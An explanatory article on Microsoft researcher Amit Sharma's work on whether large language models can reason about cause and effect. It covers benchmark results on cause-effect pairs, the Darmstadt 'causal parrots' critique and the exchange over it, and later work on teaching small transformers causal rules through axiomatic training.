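# Amit Sharma on whether large language models reason causally

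## December 2022 to mid-2023: from scepticism to "too good to ignore"

Amit Sharma is a principal researcher at Microsoft Research India who works on causal inference, the branch of statistics and computer science that tries to tell causes from correlations. He co-created DoWhy, an open-source library for causal inference. Since December 2022 he has also studied whether large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, can answer questions about cause and effect.

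Sharma expected large language models to fail at causal reasoning, and his earlier work suggests why. His Microsoft page, *Amit Sharma*, discusses the common claim that recommendations drive roughly 30 to 80% of online activity. His own research estimated that Amazon's recommendations cause less than 10% of traffic. After years of showing that correlations can overstate causal effects, he had reason to doubt that a system trained to predict text could reason about causes.

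### Why observation leaves the cause open

Smokers get lung cancer more often than non-smokers. Smoking might cause the cancer, but in *Cancer and Smoking* (1957) the statistician Ronald Fisher pointed out two other possible explanations. Early cancer, or a pre-cancerous condition with chronic inflammation, might lead people to take up cigarettes, or some genotype might incline people both to smoke and to develop cancer. All three explanations can produce the same data on who smokes and who has cancer, so collecting more of that data doesn't help to tell them apart.

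It took knowledge from outside the table to dispel Fisher's doubts. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, a time trend discredited the genetic explanation in the 1950s. Lung cancer had become more common within a few decades, in the same half-century in which smoking spread, and a population's genes do not change that fast. The clean test would have been to randomly assign young people to smoke until middle age, but nobody was going to do that.

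Assigning people to smoke would be an *intervention*: setting a variable to a value from outside, as opposed to merely observing that value. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, build their definition of cause on this idea. Write do(x) for the act of forcing X to take the value x while leaving the rest of the system alone. Then X causes Y if

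P(Y | do(x)) ≠ P(Y | do(x′))

for some two values x and x′. In words, the distribution of Y depends on what someone forces X to be. If Fisher's genetic story were the whole truth, smokers would still have more cancer than non-smokers, yet forcing everybody to smoke, or everybody to quit, would leave the cancer rate where it was.

A *causal graph* is a diagram of this kind of knowledge. An arrow runs from A to B when A directly causes B, meaning that setting A to a different value changes B even while every other variable in the diagram stays fixed. A *structural causal model* (SCM) also gives an equation for each variable in terms of its causes and chance, for instance cancer = f(smoking, genes, chance). *Causal discovery* means working out which variables cause which, and the pairwise version is limited to deciding which of two variables is the cause.

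All of that concerns causes in general. Courts and doctors often want to know what caused one particular event, which is a question of *actual causality*. For example, if Bob smoked and got lung cancer, did his smoking cause it?

### ChatGPT and the cause-effect pairs

In June 2023, on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*, Sharma described his first test of ChatGPT. He had been "quite smug" when it came out, because he reasoned that causal conclusions need interventional data and language models have only observations. He gave it what he took to be an easy question, whether smoking causes lung cancer, and it answered correctly. He thought that sentence might just be too common, so he asked whether lung cancer causes smoking, and it said no. He then went through the causal relationships that people in his field usually discuss, found the accuracy "astounding", and lost some sleep over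 what he would do as a researcher.

Sharma's point about data still stands, but his argument went wrong in treating text like a table of passive measurements. Text is full of conclusions that people have drawn from trials, twin studies and time trends, and a model can learn these conclusions without ever seeing the data behind them. On the same podcast, Sharma's colleague Emre Kıcıman described GPT-4 in roughly these terms, saying it has read so much of the internet that it has captured common sense and domain knowledge that one would normally expect only from a human.

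To test this properly, Sharma used the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a benchmark assembled by Mooij and colleagues. Each item contains measurements of two real variables, such as the altitude and mean temperature of weather stations, and the task is to identify which is the cause. Conventional methods use only the numbers. One family of them tries to write each variable as a function of the other plus independent noise. If this works in only one direction, the method treats that direction as the causal one. Mooij and colleagues got 63% accuracy (give or take 10 points) from one of their best methods, compared with 50% for guessing.

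In *Benchmarking causal discovery using ChatGPT*, Sharma gave the model only the names of the variables, not the measurements. For each pair he asked "Does changing A cause a change in B?", then asked again with A and B swapped, requiring a one-word yes or no each time. The score was the average over both questions, so a model that always said yes would get 50%. He reported 92.5% on 75 pairs (the project's page has 74) out of the 108 now in the benchmark. He put the best data-based methods at 70 to 80%.

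That number is impressive, but the comparison is slightly odd. People decided the correct answers largely by thinking about what the variable names mean. Seven of the pairs concern abalone, a sea snail, with age as the cause of length, diameter, weight and so on. Mooij and colleagues justify this by noting that waiting changes a snail's length, whereas changing its length by surgery would not change its age. ChatGPT used the same kind of knowledge, which the conventional methods lacked. Age is also the cause in at least eighteen of the 100 pairs in the 2014 version, so knowing that only time makes things older is enough to get many pairs right.

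Sharma called the exercise a "fun exploration", warned that the model was not guaranteed to get the causal direction right, and expected that domain experts would have to verify its answers before anyone used them.

### The figures of May 2023

The test grew into a paper, *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, which Sharma wrote with Kıcıman, Robert Ness and Chenhao Tan in the spring of 2023. By then they had GPT-4 as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. Sharma gave the main results in a thread in May 2023:

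| Task | What the model had to do | Figure in Sharma's thread |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise causal discovery | Say which of two variables is the cause | 97% correct |
| Neuropathic pain, pairs | The same, for nerve damage and its symptoms | 96% correct |
| Neuropathic pain, full graph | Find the arrows among all the variables | F1 up from 0.1 to 0.7 with a new prompt |
| Everyday counterfactuals | Say what would have happened if something had been different | 92% correct |
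| Necessary and sufficient causes | Judge whether an act in a short story was either | 86% correct |

The table shows why Sharma, who had been a sceptic, changed his mind. Later models have long since replaced both models in it, so the scores are not a guide to what LLMs can do at the end of 2026.

In the abstract of a later talk, *Causal Inference and Large Language Models*, Sharma put the pairwise score 13 points above existing algorithms. He also used the term he and his co-authors had coined, knowledge-based reasoning, for the way the models inferred causes from text and variable names instead of from measurements. He called it "distinct from and complementary to" conventional causal discovery. That seems right, and it is a better description than a ranking that puts the LLM above statistical methods.

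The pain results are the most instructive, because somebody else had just got terrible ones. In January 2023 Tu, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Causal-Discovery Performance of ChatGPT in the context of Neuropathic Pain Diagnosis*, took 50 true and 50 false causal claims from a medical graph that links damaged nerve roots to symptoms, and had ChatGPT mark each one true or false. It never accepted a false claim. But it accepted only 6 of the 50 true ones. The F1 score combines precision P (how many of the accepted claims are right) with recall R (how many of the true claims the model finds):

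F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2 × 1 × 0.12 / 1.12 ≈ 0.21

Some of the terms were in Swedish, which probably made the task harder. The answers were also unstable. Tu and colleagues list 18 true claims that they put to ChatGPT on two successive days; it accepted five on the first day and none on the second.

Sharma reached 0.7 by changing the prompt, as he explained on the Microsoft Research podcast. Adding the line "you are an expert in causal reasoning" raised scores by 5 percentage points on the datasets the team was testing, which he found shocking. The team then replaced the two yes-or-no questions with a single question about which causal direction was more likely, such as between altitude and temperature. They added a third option for no link where needed, and had the model explain its answer step by step. Sharma guessed that comparing options is easier than judging a single claim on its own.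 Tu and colleagues' results fit that guess, since a model that answers "false" to nearly every claim can't do that when it has to choose a direction.

The gap between 96% on the pain pairs and an F1 of 0.7 on the pain graph matters more than either number. With pairs, the model is told that a link exists and only has to choose its direction. Analysts need the full graph, for which the model also has to work out which variables aren't linked and leave out arrows for causes that act only through another variable. If smoking caused cancer entirely through tar in the lungs, a graph with all three variables should have no arrow straight from smoking to cancer, even though "smoking causes cancer" is true. An F1 of 0.7 could mean that three in ten of the arrows drawn are wrong and three in ten of the real arrows are missing. That is far better than 0.1, but the graph would still need a lot of checking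 before anyone could use it.

### Alice, the ball and the brick wall

For actual causality, the team used vignettes, short stories in plain English that researchers had collected to show where simple definitions of "cause" fail. In Sharma's example on the podcast, Alice catches a ball that would otherwise have hit a brick wall with a window behind it. The question is whether her catch kept the window safe.

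Most people would say no, Sharma thought, because the wall would have stopped the ball anyway. The formal analysis splits the question in two. An act is a *necessary* cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. It is a *sufficient* cause if the outcome follows from it whatever else happens. A small SCM makes the check mechanical. Let A = 1 if Alice catches the ball, B = 1 if the wall is standing, and S = 1 if the window is safe. Then

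S = A or B

In the story, A (the catch) and B (the wall) are both 1. If A is set to 0 and the wall stays, S is still 1, so the catch was not necessary. If A is 1 and the wall is removed, S is also 1, so the catch was sufficient.

But A and B play the same part in that equation, so by these two tests the wall is also sufficient but not necessary, although the ball never touched it. An account of actual causality has to capture that difference, and Sharma remarked that researchers tend to struggle to say what they mean by the cause. He considered turning an English story into logic one of the hardest parts of the problem. GPT-4 went straight from the story to an answer in English, "sidestepping the logical reasoning" as he put it, and got about 86% right, while GPT-3.5 did badly.

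Textbooks are full of these stories, so GPT-4 could have memorised them. The team therefore wrote new stories set in a laboratory, where Alice might drop a test tube instead of catching a ball, and GPT-4 did about as well. This is the best evidence in the 2023 material that the model was doing more than repeating memorised answers, but it is not conclusive. From Sharma's description, the new stories may well have kept the logical structure of the old ones, and a model could have learned that structure.

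The 86% figure was soon out of date. Two years later, Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini on cases of causation that philosophers still argue about, and found that the models could identify the causes correctly.

### What went wrong

Sharma reported the failures in the same thread as the scores. In one, a model that could tell cause from effect in pairs of variables from engineering and soil science got an abalone pair wrong, even though the benchmark's answer, that the snail's age explains its size, takes no expertise to work out. The errors did not cluster in obscure fields, so users could not tell from the subject which answers to double-check. In his talk, Sharma called the failure modes "unpredictable".

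Some apparent errors came from faults in the question. Kıcıman described one about ozone and radiation, where GPT-4 gave the opposite of the benchmark's answer. The benchmark has sunlight driving ozone near the ground. Kıcıman said the direction is reversed in the stratosphere, and that GPT-4 gave both answers correctly once somebody asked whether the question was ambiguous. That correction depends on a person suspecting a problem with the question.

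A jump from 0.1 to 0.7 after a change of prompt suggests that the model has stored more than the first prompt drew out, but it also shows how risky it is to choose a prompt without an answer key. Sharma suggested that what is being tested may be "the prompt plus a language model", and he left the robustness of the prompt as an open question. He hoped that the step-by-step explanations would help experts see when to distrust an answer, but he was less sure about non-experts. His own team had no idea what radiculopathy or lumbago meant when they began, and he admitted that people in that position "may be fooled".

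The models also did poorly at human causal judgement, where the right answer is whatever people would say about who or what caused an event. These judgements depend on what is normal and what is expected of someone. Kıcıman had heard of a hedge fund that sued a newspaper over an exposé, after which its investors fled and the fund collapsed, all during a financial crisis. Whether the fund would have failed anyway is a question about necessity, and data on other hedge funds could help answer it. But calculating with A and B can't settle whether the newspaper is to blame when publishing exposés is part of its job. GPT-3.5 also struggled with causal questions that didn't involve blame. Dettki, Lake and colleagues later compared people with four LLMs on small problems in which several causes share one effect, and reported in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* that GPT-3.5's inferences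 were often nonsensical.

Sharma acknowledged that memorised relationships explain part of the scores. Kıcıman explained that, for causal discovery, the team could not tell how likely the model was to have memorised any particular fact, but could tell whether the model, having seen the fact in a table or graph, could use it to correctly answer a question in ordinary language. The team also deleted words from the questions, expecting the loss of a key word to confuse the model but not the loss of a trivial one. From August 2023, the "causal parrots" critique raised the question of whether this sort of recall should count as causal reasoning at all, and Sharma returned to memorisation with formal tests in 2025 and 2026.

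Kıcıman had already conceded much of this. He did not think an LLM could identify what causes what in a phenomenon that nobody has studied or named. Tu and colleagues had made the same point more sharply in January, arguing that benchmarks built on known facts reward knowledge, whereas causal discovery is meant to find out what nobody knows yet. In May, Sharma himself advised people not to trust LLMs in critical uses yet.

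### Who draws the graph

Sharma's argument for using a source of causal knowledge that nobody can fully trust starts from a bottleneck in his own field. According to the abstract of his talk, data alone cannot supply the causal graph, so experts have to provide it and then verify it. Statisticians have good methods for estimating the size of an effect once they have a graph, but getting one takes so much work that many analyses never happen, he said on the podcast. When somebody does assume a graph, it is very hard to tell afterwards how good it was.

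Microsoft's *DoWhy evolves to independent PyWhy model to help causal inference grow* describes causal analysis as four basic steps. The analyst writes down the assumptions as a graph, works out whether the data can yield the effect under those assumptions, estimates the effect, and then tries to refute the result. Sharma wanted to use LLMs mainly for the first and last steps. An LLM can produce a candidate graph from a system's documentation. It can also help find missing arrows or a missing confounder (a common cause, like Fisher's genotype) in a graph that a person has drawn, and it can suggest instrumental variables, which shift the supposed cause and affect the outcome only through it. A cigarette tax might serve as one for smoking. Statistical methods would still produce the estimate.

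At the end of the analysis, the LLM suggests robustness checks. Sharma's example was the negative control, a variable that certainly does not cause the outcome. Owning a lighter, for instance, does not cause lung cancer. If an analysis finds that it does, the graph is missing a common cause, in this case smoking. Thinking up such variables is "more of an art than science", Sharma said, and in preliminary experiments LLMs seemed able to help.

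This use requires much less of the model than its scores might tempt people to ask. An expert who reads the draft closely can fix a wrong arrow in a minute. But the approach saves time by having experts do less, and an error that a tired reader misses will affect the estimate without any visible sign. Using the same model to draft the graph and choose the checks makes this worse, because it may well miss the same confounder both times. Sharma said on the podcast that LLMs could "substitute or at least help" the people who set up these analyses, and the evidence he had in mid-2023 supported the claim that they could help.

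## August 2023 to 2024: the "causal parrots" critique and the exchange with it

In August 2023, four researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt argued in *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) that LLMs "cannot be causal", and that when they answer a causal question correctly they are reciting causal facts from their training text. The name adapts "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues had used in 2021 for language models in general. How a model produces its answers may not matter to an expert who has it draft a causal graph.

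The idea is older than Sharma's results. Willig, Zečević and colleagues (2022) set it out in *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* in June 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work underlies much of modern causal inference, had written on social media that such models were "castles in the air", and Willig and colleagues wanted to find out whether he was right. Their first answer was much more tentative than the 2023 version. They thought "something causal" might be going on implicitly, and suggested that the models were perhaps "smart dictionaries".

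### How text gets around a theorem

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: observations, interventions and counterfactuals. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, observational data alone cannot settle questions about interventions or counterfactuals. Answering them also requires causal assumptions, as it did in the dispute with Fisher over whether smoking causes lung cancer.

Zečević and colleagues give the example of countries that eat more chocolate per head also having more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79 and Switzerland at the top. An SCM in which chocolate produces laureates fits the numbers reasonably well, and so does one in which national wealth produces both chocolate consumption and laureates.

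If an LLM trained only on numbers like these, the theorem would settle the question, however large the model. But its training text also includes sentences such as "rich countries can afford both chocolate and research". These sentences are data too, and they state the kind of assumption that the numbers lack. The critics call this a "loop hole" in the theorem.

They formalize this with the *meta SCM*. The variables of an SCM usually stand for things like temperature or income, but they can also stand for causal facts. A model M₂ is "meta" with respect to another model M₁ if one can answer interventional questions about M₁ from the observational distribution of M₂. An encyclopedia works roughly this way, since a reader can learn what an intervention would do just by observing the text.

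The chocolate example makes this concrete. Give each country three fair coins, say Z for wealth, C for a taste for chocolate and L for a talent for research. Chocolate consumption is high (X = 1) only if Z and C both come up heads, and laureates are plentiful (Y = 1) only if Z and L both do:

X = Z and C

Y = Z and L

The chance of many laureates is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Now look only at countries with high chocolate consumption. They must all be wealthy, so only L is still in doubt:

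P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = P(Z = C = L = 1) / P(Z = C = 1) = (1/8) / (1/4) = 1/2

Suppose instead that a government forces consumption up. Handing out chocolate does nothing to Z or L, so

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(Z = L = 1) = 1/4

Someone who had only the observations would see chocolate-eating countries doing twice as well as the average, and might recommend chocolate.

The meta SCM for this example has a single variable, whose value is the causal graph, written as a grid of 0s and 1s. The only 1s are for the arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to laureates. To find out what forced consumption would do, one looks up the cell for an arrow from chocolate to laureates, which contains a 0. Forcing people to eat chocolate therefore has no effect on laureates, and the answer is the base rate, 1/4. The base rate still has to come from ordinary counting, but the grid is how one knows to use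 1/4 rather than 1/2.

On this account, an LLM does something similar with sentences. The question "Does altitude affect temperature?" and the statement "altitude affects temperature" tend to appear together because both exist as a result of the same physical fact, though neither causes the other. A model trained to predict text can therefore learn to follow the question with the statement. But statements in the training text may be false, which would explain why models get some causal questions right and others wrong. This also fits the failures that Sharma had called unpredictable.

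### A conjecture that is hard to test

Zečević and colleagues put the claim as a conjecture. If Q is a causal question, A the recorded fact that answers it and f the LLM, then

f(Q) = A ⇔ f(Q) minimises training error

According to the critics, the model gives the right causal answer only because the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training error. They expect the same after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), with the model reciting facts from the new examples instead.

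Proving this would require identifying the meta SCM behind the training text, showing that the recorded facts are the best answers under the training objective, and showing that LLMs give those facts as answers. They attempted only the last. They describe the other two as infeasible, or at least "fiendishly difficult", and concede that they have no definitive answer.

A correct answer that could have come from the training text is consistent with the conjecture, but it is equally consistent with a model that worked the answer out. Wrong answers are also consistent with the conjecture, because the critics allow that models fail to recite much of what they have read (they call such models "underwhelming" parrots). Almost the only result that could count against the conjecture is a correct answer that no text could have supplied, and the critics' own experiments contain a few.

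### Chains, invented words and noisy graphs

The team tested GPT-3, Aleph Alpha's Luminous and Meta's OPT, and later added GPT-4. Twenty questions were about causal chains of up to ten variables, for example "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" Some covered only part of a chain, and others shuffled the links or used random letters. Fifteen more questions used words instead of letters, including invented ones such as Quab, Blaong and Wahrg.

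| Model | Chains, plain question | Chains, with worked examples | Words, plain question | Words, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 45% | 100% | 33% | 73% |
| Luminous | 50% | 75% | 47% | 60% |
| OPT | 20% | 80% | 27% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | not run | 87% | 100% |

The older models did very poorly on the plain questions. Given that A causes B and B causes C, GPT-3 answered that it lacked the information to say whether A causes B. Always answering yes would have scored 75% on the causal chains, better than any of the three models.

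Before the real question, the team put worked examples in the prompt, each a similar question with its reasoning and answer written out. The table gives the best result over different numbers of examples, so it somewhat overstates how well the models did. With one example, Luminous got 75%, exactly what it would get by always saying yes. With eight, it got 30%, close to the 25% it would get by always saying no. The critics rightly dismiss this difference as a change in answering habits.

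GPT-3's improvement is harder to dismiss. It got 17 of the 20 chain questions right after one example, and all 20 after four. Zečević and colleagues object that once the prompt contains a line of reasoning, nobody can tell understanding from mirroring, although they add that children often learn arithmetic in much the same way. The objection is fair, but mirroring a line of reasoning with new letters differs from reciting a causal fact, because the answer to whether A causes C isn't in any encyclopedia.

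GPT-4 got every chain right without being given examples. The critics suspect that their questions had leaked into its training data, though they say they can't prove it. A 2022 version of their paper, which included some of the questions, was public before GPT-4 was trained, and by using OpenAI's service they had agreed to let the company use their queries. The worry is reasonable, but the 2022 version printed the older models' answers, many of them wrong or useless, so it would have been a poor source of correct answers.

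The questions with invented words are better evidence. Zečević and colleagues do not list them among the questions that may have leaked, and GPT-4 answered all six correctly without worked examples. Six is a very small sample, but nobody has written down what Quabs cause, so GPT-4 must have used the information in the question. A defender of the conjecture could reply that GPT-4 learned from text that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. But then GPT-4 would be applying a general rule to new material, which the word "parrot" does not describe very well.

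The critics also had the models draw causal graphs for six small datasets, on subjects such as driving, cancer and recovery from illness. For every pair of variables, they asked about both directions in five wordings, from "Are X and Y causally related?" to "Does X influence Y?" The graphs were noisy, and GPT-3's changed considerably with the wording. The paper describes GPT-4 as "as bad" here as its predecessors, which is too harsh on one measure and about right on another. On the five datasets they scored, GPT-4's F1 scores ran from 0.51 to 0.64, and GPT-3's from 0.11 to 0.47. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 on only one of the five when measured by the number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to correct the graph. GPT-3 drew few arrows, and the true graphs have few, which kept its count low.

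They did not score GPT-4 on the sixth, a textbook example about an earthquake, a burglar alarm and two people who might phone. GPT-4 answered that it had no information about the two people, so it could not say what would make them call. That seems like the right answer to the question as they asked it.

None of the five wordings made the model choose between two directions, whereas the Microsoft team's later prompt did. The two teams' graph results therefore come from different prompts as well as different data, so the gap between them is weak evidence about which team is right.

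In its last experiment, the Darmstadt team built something close to a "causal parrot", a program that answers causal questions by looking up stored sentences. The team took 16,567 cause-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, wrote each one out as sentences, and added reversed, false versions. A GPT-3 model turned every sentence into a list of numbers that represents its content. To answer a new question, the program found the most similar stored sentence and copied its label, true or false. It answered the question about smoking and cancer correctly in all five wordings because ConceptNet contains that fact. The F1 score rose from 0.11 to 0.61 on the driving dataset but fell from 0.20 to zero on altitude and temperature. Pure lookup can therefore produce uneven results like those of LLMs, but the experiment doesn't show whether LLMs get theirs by lookup.

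### The exchange over the Tübingen pairs

Zečević and colleagues wrote that their results complement those of Kıcıman, Sharma and their co-authors. They also noted that Kıcıman and Sharma's team had already cited the earlier version of the parrot idea as a reasonable explanation of its own findings. Sharma does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply to the August 2023 paper, so this account of his side relies mostly on what he and Kıcıman had said before it came out.

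The critics mainly challenged the high score on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs. They objected that Mooij and colleagues did not guarantee that the benchmark's labels were correct, and that some were educated guesses. This is true, but it doesn't explain a high score. Random errors in the labels would lower the score of a model that gave the right answers. Errors would raise a model's score only if it had memorised them or made the same guesses as the people who wrote the labels.

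Their other objection is better. Pair 85 consists of the week of measurement, from 1 to 14, and the protein content of cows' milk. They consider hit-or-miss accuracy on items like this "meaningless". As with the snails' ages, a model needs no expertise to get it right, because the protein content of milk can't affect what week it is. A high score on such pairs is good evidence that an LLM knows the causal direction between familiar variables, but poor evidence that it could work out the direction for unfamiliar ones.

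Sharma and Kıcıman had largely granted this two months earlier. Kıcıman said on the Microsoft Research podcast that, compared with data-based methods, the LLM is "not doing the same task". He described the model as storing knowledge and recognising when to recall it. For instance, it identifies infection as the consequence that matters when a doctor does or doesn't wash their hands, whereas for someone else it might not be. He left open whether this process was "probabilistic" or "some more sophisticated reasoning".

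Kıcıman's distinction between recalling a fact and transforming it to answer a new question is a problem for the parrot account. Someone who has read a table of nerve injuries and can then answer a patient's question in plain English has relied on memory, but has also transformed what they remembered. It is hard to say how much the model did this in the Tübingen test, because the question there is so close to the stored fact.

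### A quarrel partly about a word

The two sides largely agreed on how to use LLMs in practice, and neither thought an LLM could replace methods that analyse data. Zečević and colleagues recommended using LLMs as a "head start" for learning and inference, but not relying on them alone. Sharma wanted LLMs to draft graphs for experts to correct, and in 2025 he argued that even memorised facts are useful to scientists.

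They disagree about what counts as "causal". The Darmstadt paper distinguishes *knowing* a causal fact from *understanding* it, and suggests that understanding comes from learning on physical measurements. By that standard, most people do not understand that smoking causes cancer, because they read it or heard it from somebody. The paper's formal definition also undermines its title. Under that definition, a model is causal with respect to a question if it can answer with the right interventional fact, and "it does not matter where" the fact came from. An LLM that answers correctly about chocolate and laureates is therefore causal with respect to that question.

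Pearl partly changed his mind in Mackenzie's *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), an interview from that September. He said he had to reconsider his proof that observational studies can't answer causal questions, because text may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. He compared this to learning from teachers who never ran an experiment and got all their knowledge from books. The proof alone therefore can't show that LLMs are unable to answer causal questions, although Zečević and colleagues still give it as one of their three reasons.

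Pearl still denied that ChatGPT has a causal model. He had given it a puzzle about a prisoner and two riflemen, either of whose shots would kill the prisoner. After some prompting, it answered that the prisoner would have died even if one rifleman had held fire, which Pearl called an "A+ answer". But he said that anyone who asked it a question about inoculations with the same causal structure would have to start again from scratch.

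### Whether a model can go beyond what it has read

Pearl's prediction and the critics' statement that one can't expect "any sort of generalization in terms of causal prowess" are both empirical claims, and the two sides do disagree about them. Kıcıman said on the podcast that he became open to the idea of causal abilities in LLMs after reading research showing that their architecture can represent any computation, so that "all bets are off" about what they might have learned. Zečević and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that being able to represent something doesn't make it easy for a network to learn. Both points are correct, and only tests can settle the disagreement. GPT-4's results on the new laboratory stories count somewhat against Pearl's prediction, though he was talking about ChatGPT.

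The most direct answer to the parrot claim was *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind and Stanford. The paper distinguishes *passive* data, which the learner had no say in, from *observational* data, in which nobody intervened. Internet text is passive but not purely observational, because it is full of other people's interventions, from published experiments to accounts of someone fixing a bug.

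They then trained a small network, not an LLM, to copy an expert working with systems of five linked variables. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to push a chosen variable as high as possible. In the training examples, variable D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the test it was a main influence on E. The network discovered this link by running its own experiments and then used it. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simple rules of thumb or correlations. The network had learned a way to discover causal links that were absent from its training examples.

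The same team gave a language model with 70 billion parameters a game in which one feature of an object (colour, shape or texture) secretly determines the reward. The four examples in the prompt covered only two of the features. The model could handle the third, but only when the examples came with explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues are cautious about generalising from these results because their causal systems were small and their prompts carefully chosen. They in effect concede that passive learning shouldn't be expected to match active learning. Even so, the experiments refute the general claim that a system trained on passive data can only repeat the causal facts in it.

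Later tests on LLMs partly support both sides. In 2024, Chi and colleagues built a benchmark, CausalProbe-2024, from news that the models could not have seen in training. According to *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026), even the best models of the time did significantly worse on it, which suggests that memorisation had inflated their earlier scores. The drop does not show that the models relied only on memorisation, however. *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?* (2025) found that larger models generally did better and handled altered questions better, but that every model it covered still had difficulties, especially with counterfactuals.

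*Causal Tongue-Tie* (May 2026) doesn't fit neatly with either view. It tested models on questions whose stated facts contradict common sense. Their yes-or-no answers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because they relied on common sense instead of the stated facts. Yet a probe, which reads an answer off a model's internal activity, recovered the right answer about 97% of the time. This differs from parroting, in which a model gives right answers without understanding them, because these models gave wrong answers even when the right ones were present internally. A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so the result doesn't show that the models reasoned their way to the right answers. But it does mean that a wrong answer is weaker evidence that a model lacks the relevant information than researchers assumed in the 2023 tests.

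### The Vancouver workshop

In February 2024 Sharma and his critics ran a workshop together called "Are Large Language Models Simply Causal Parrots?" at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Vancouver. AAAI's programme lists Zečević as chair and Sharma as a committee member. Dhami and Kersting, who wrote the critique with Zečević and Willig, were also among the organisers, according to AIhub's *#AAAI2024 workshops round-up 2* (2024).

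Alex Molak, another of the organisers, wrote the summary there. Kıcıman argued that LLMs can be useful in applied causal work even if their causal abilities don't fully generalise. Lampinen said that LLMs can learn generalisable causal strategies under certain conditions, which existing models probably don't meet. This is a more cautious position than one might expect from his paper. Pearl considered whether LLMs might learn a partial, implicit model of the world.

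In the open discussion at the end, some participants were convinced that LLMs are causal parrots, while others thought it might be too early to say. Abdelrahman Zayed, a doctoral student who attended, remembered more of a debate. In the Causal Bandits Podcast's *Causal Bandits at AAAI 2024* (2024), he described people arguing for both sides, and one person near the end saying that very large language models had existed for only about five years and that everyone should wait. The organisers never filed a formal report, according to Akinli-Kocak, Bianco and colleagues in the association's account of that year's workshops, so there is no joint statement of what Sharma and the Darmstadt group agreed on.

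## From 2024: knowing causal relationships versus reasoning from them

In December 2024, Sharma gave the first talk of the day at a workshop on causality and large models at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference held in Vancouver (CaLM Workshop, *Workshop Schedule & Format*, 2024). According to the abstract of the talk, *Teaching causal reasoning to language models*, LLMs identify causes and effects with "remarkable accuracy", but reasoning over these relationships "remains a challenge".

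In 2023 he and his co-authors had called both abilities knowledge-based reasoning. A model that outputs "smoking causes lung cancer" has supplied one arrow of a causal graph. Someone with ten such arrows still has to work out what they jointly imply, such as whether one variable affects another three steps away. The Tübingen pairs tested only whether a model could supply arrows. Separating the two abilities let Sharma accept much of the critics' argument about recall and still hold that the recalled knowledge was useful. It also let him try to train the weaker ability.

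### Two rules to teach

His method was *axiomatic training*, which means training a model on many worked demonstrations of a single causal rule, or axiom. An axiom is a statement that a theory takes as given and uses to derive others. Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues, with Sharma as last author, tried the method on two rules in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024).

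The first rule is transitivity: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. This rule has exceptions. Suppose a lever moves a heater between "off" and "low", and a smoke alarm sounds only when the heater is on "high". The lever affects the heater and the heater affects the alarm, but the lever never affects the alarm. The paper excludes such cases by assuming that one variable's lack of effect on another does not depend on the particular numbers in the model.

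The second rule, d-separation, lets us work out from the graph alone which variables carry no information about each other. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, whichever way the arrows point. Knowing M blocks a path of the form A → M → B or A ← M → B. In the chocolate example, M is wealth, so among wealthy countries, chocolate consumption carries no information about Nobel laureates. A path of the form A → M ← B, however, is blocked until we learn M or something that M affects.

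Suppose a burglary and an earthquake each happen with probability 1/2, independently, and an alarm rings if either does. Three equally likely combinations make it ring, and two of them include a burglar:

P(burglar | alarm) = 2/3

P(burglar | alarm, no earthquake) = 1

P(burglar | alarm, earthquake) = 1/2

Before the alarm rings, news of an earthquake says nothing about burglars. Afterwards it does.

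### Demonstrations and held-out graphs

A program can easily produce demonstrations by drawing a small graph, writing each arrow as a sentence, adding a question and computing the answer. For the graph kT → b → Q9, the text would be "kT causes b. b causes Q9. Does kT cause Q9?", with the answer yes. The names are random strings, so factual knowledge can't help answer the question.

Vashishtha and colleagues trained a network with 67 million parameters from scratch on nothing but about 175,000 demonstrations of transitivity. Its vocabulary had only 69 entries. All the training graphs were chains of three to six variables, and in some of them each arrow was reversed with probability 1/2.

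The tests used chains of up to 15 variables, longer names, sentences in shuffled order, chains with every arrow reversed, and branching graphs. Guessing would score 50%. The larger models in this table got no worked examples in the prompt:

| Transitivity test | 67-million model | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chain, 15 variables | 78% | 89% | 61% | 78% |
| Fully reversed chain, 6 variables | 98% | 92% | 62% | 69% |
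| Shuffled chain with some arrows reversed, 9 variables | 76% | 90% | 74% | 79% |
| Branching graph, 12 variables | 68% | 86% | 71% | 80% |
| Forward chain with long names, 9 variables | 48% | 100% | 71% | 93% |

The small column is for one version of the network. Versions that track word order differently do better on long names and worse elsewhere.

According to Sharma's abstract, models with fewer than 100 million parameters can surpass GPT-4. In this table they do so only on reversed chains, and GPT-4 scored 99% on those when given examples. The reversed chains weren't entirely new to the small network either. Random flipping reverses every arrow of a three-variable chain a quarter of the time, and the paper reports about 12,000 fully reversed chains in one of its training sets.

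The claim has better support on d-separation, where GPT-4 did little better than guessing. On partly reversed chains of ten variables, a small network trained on the d-separation rule scored 92%, while GPT-4 scored 50%. But the small network's score fell to 54% at 13 variables, and both models scored 52% on branching graphs of 12 variables.

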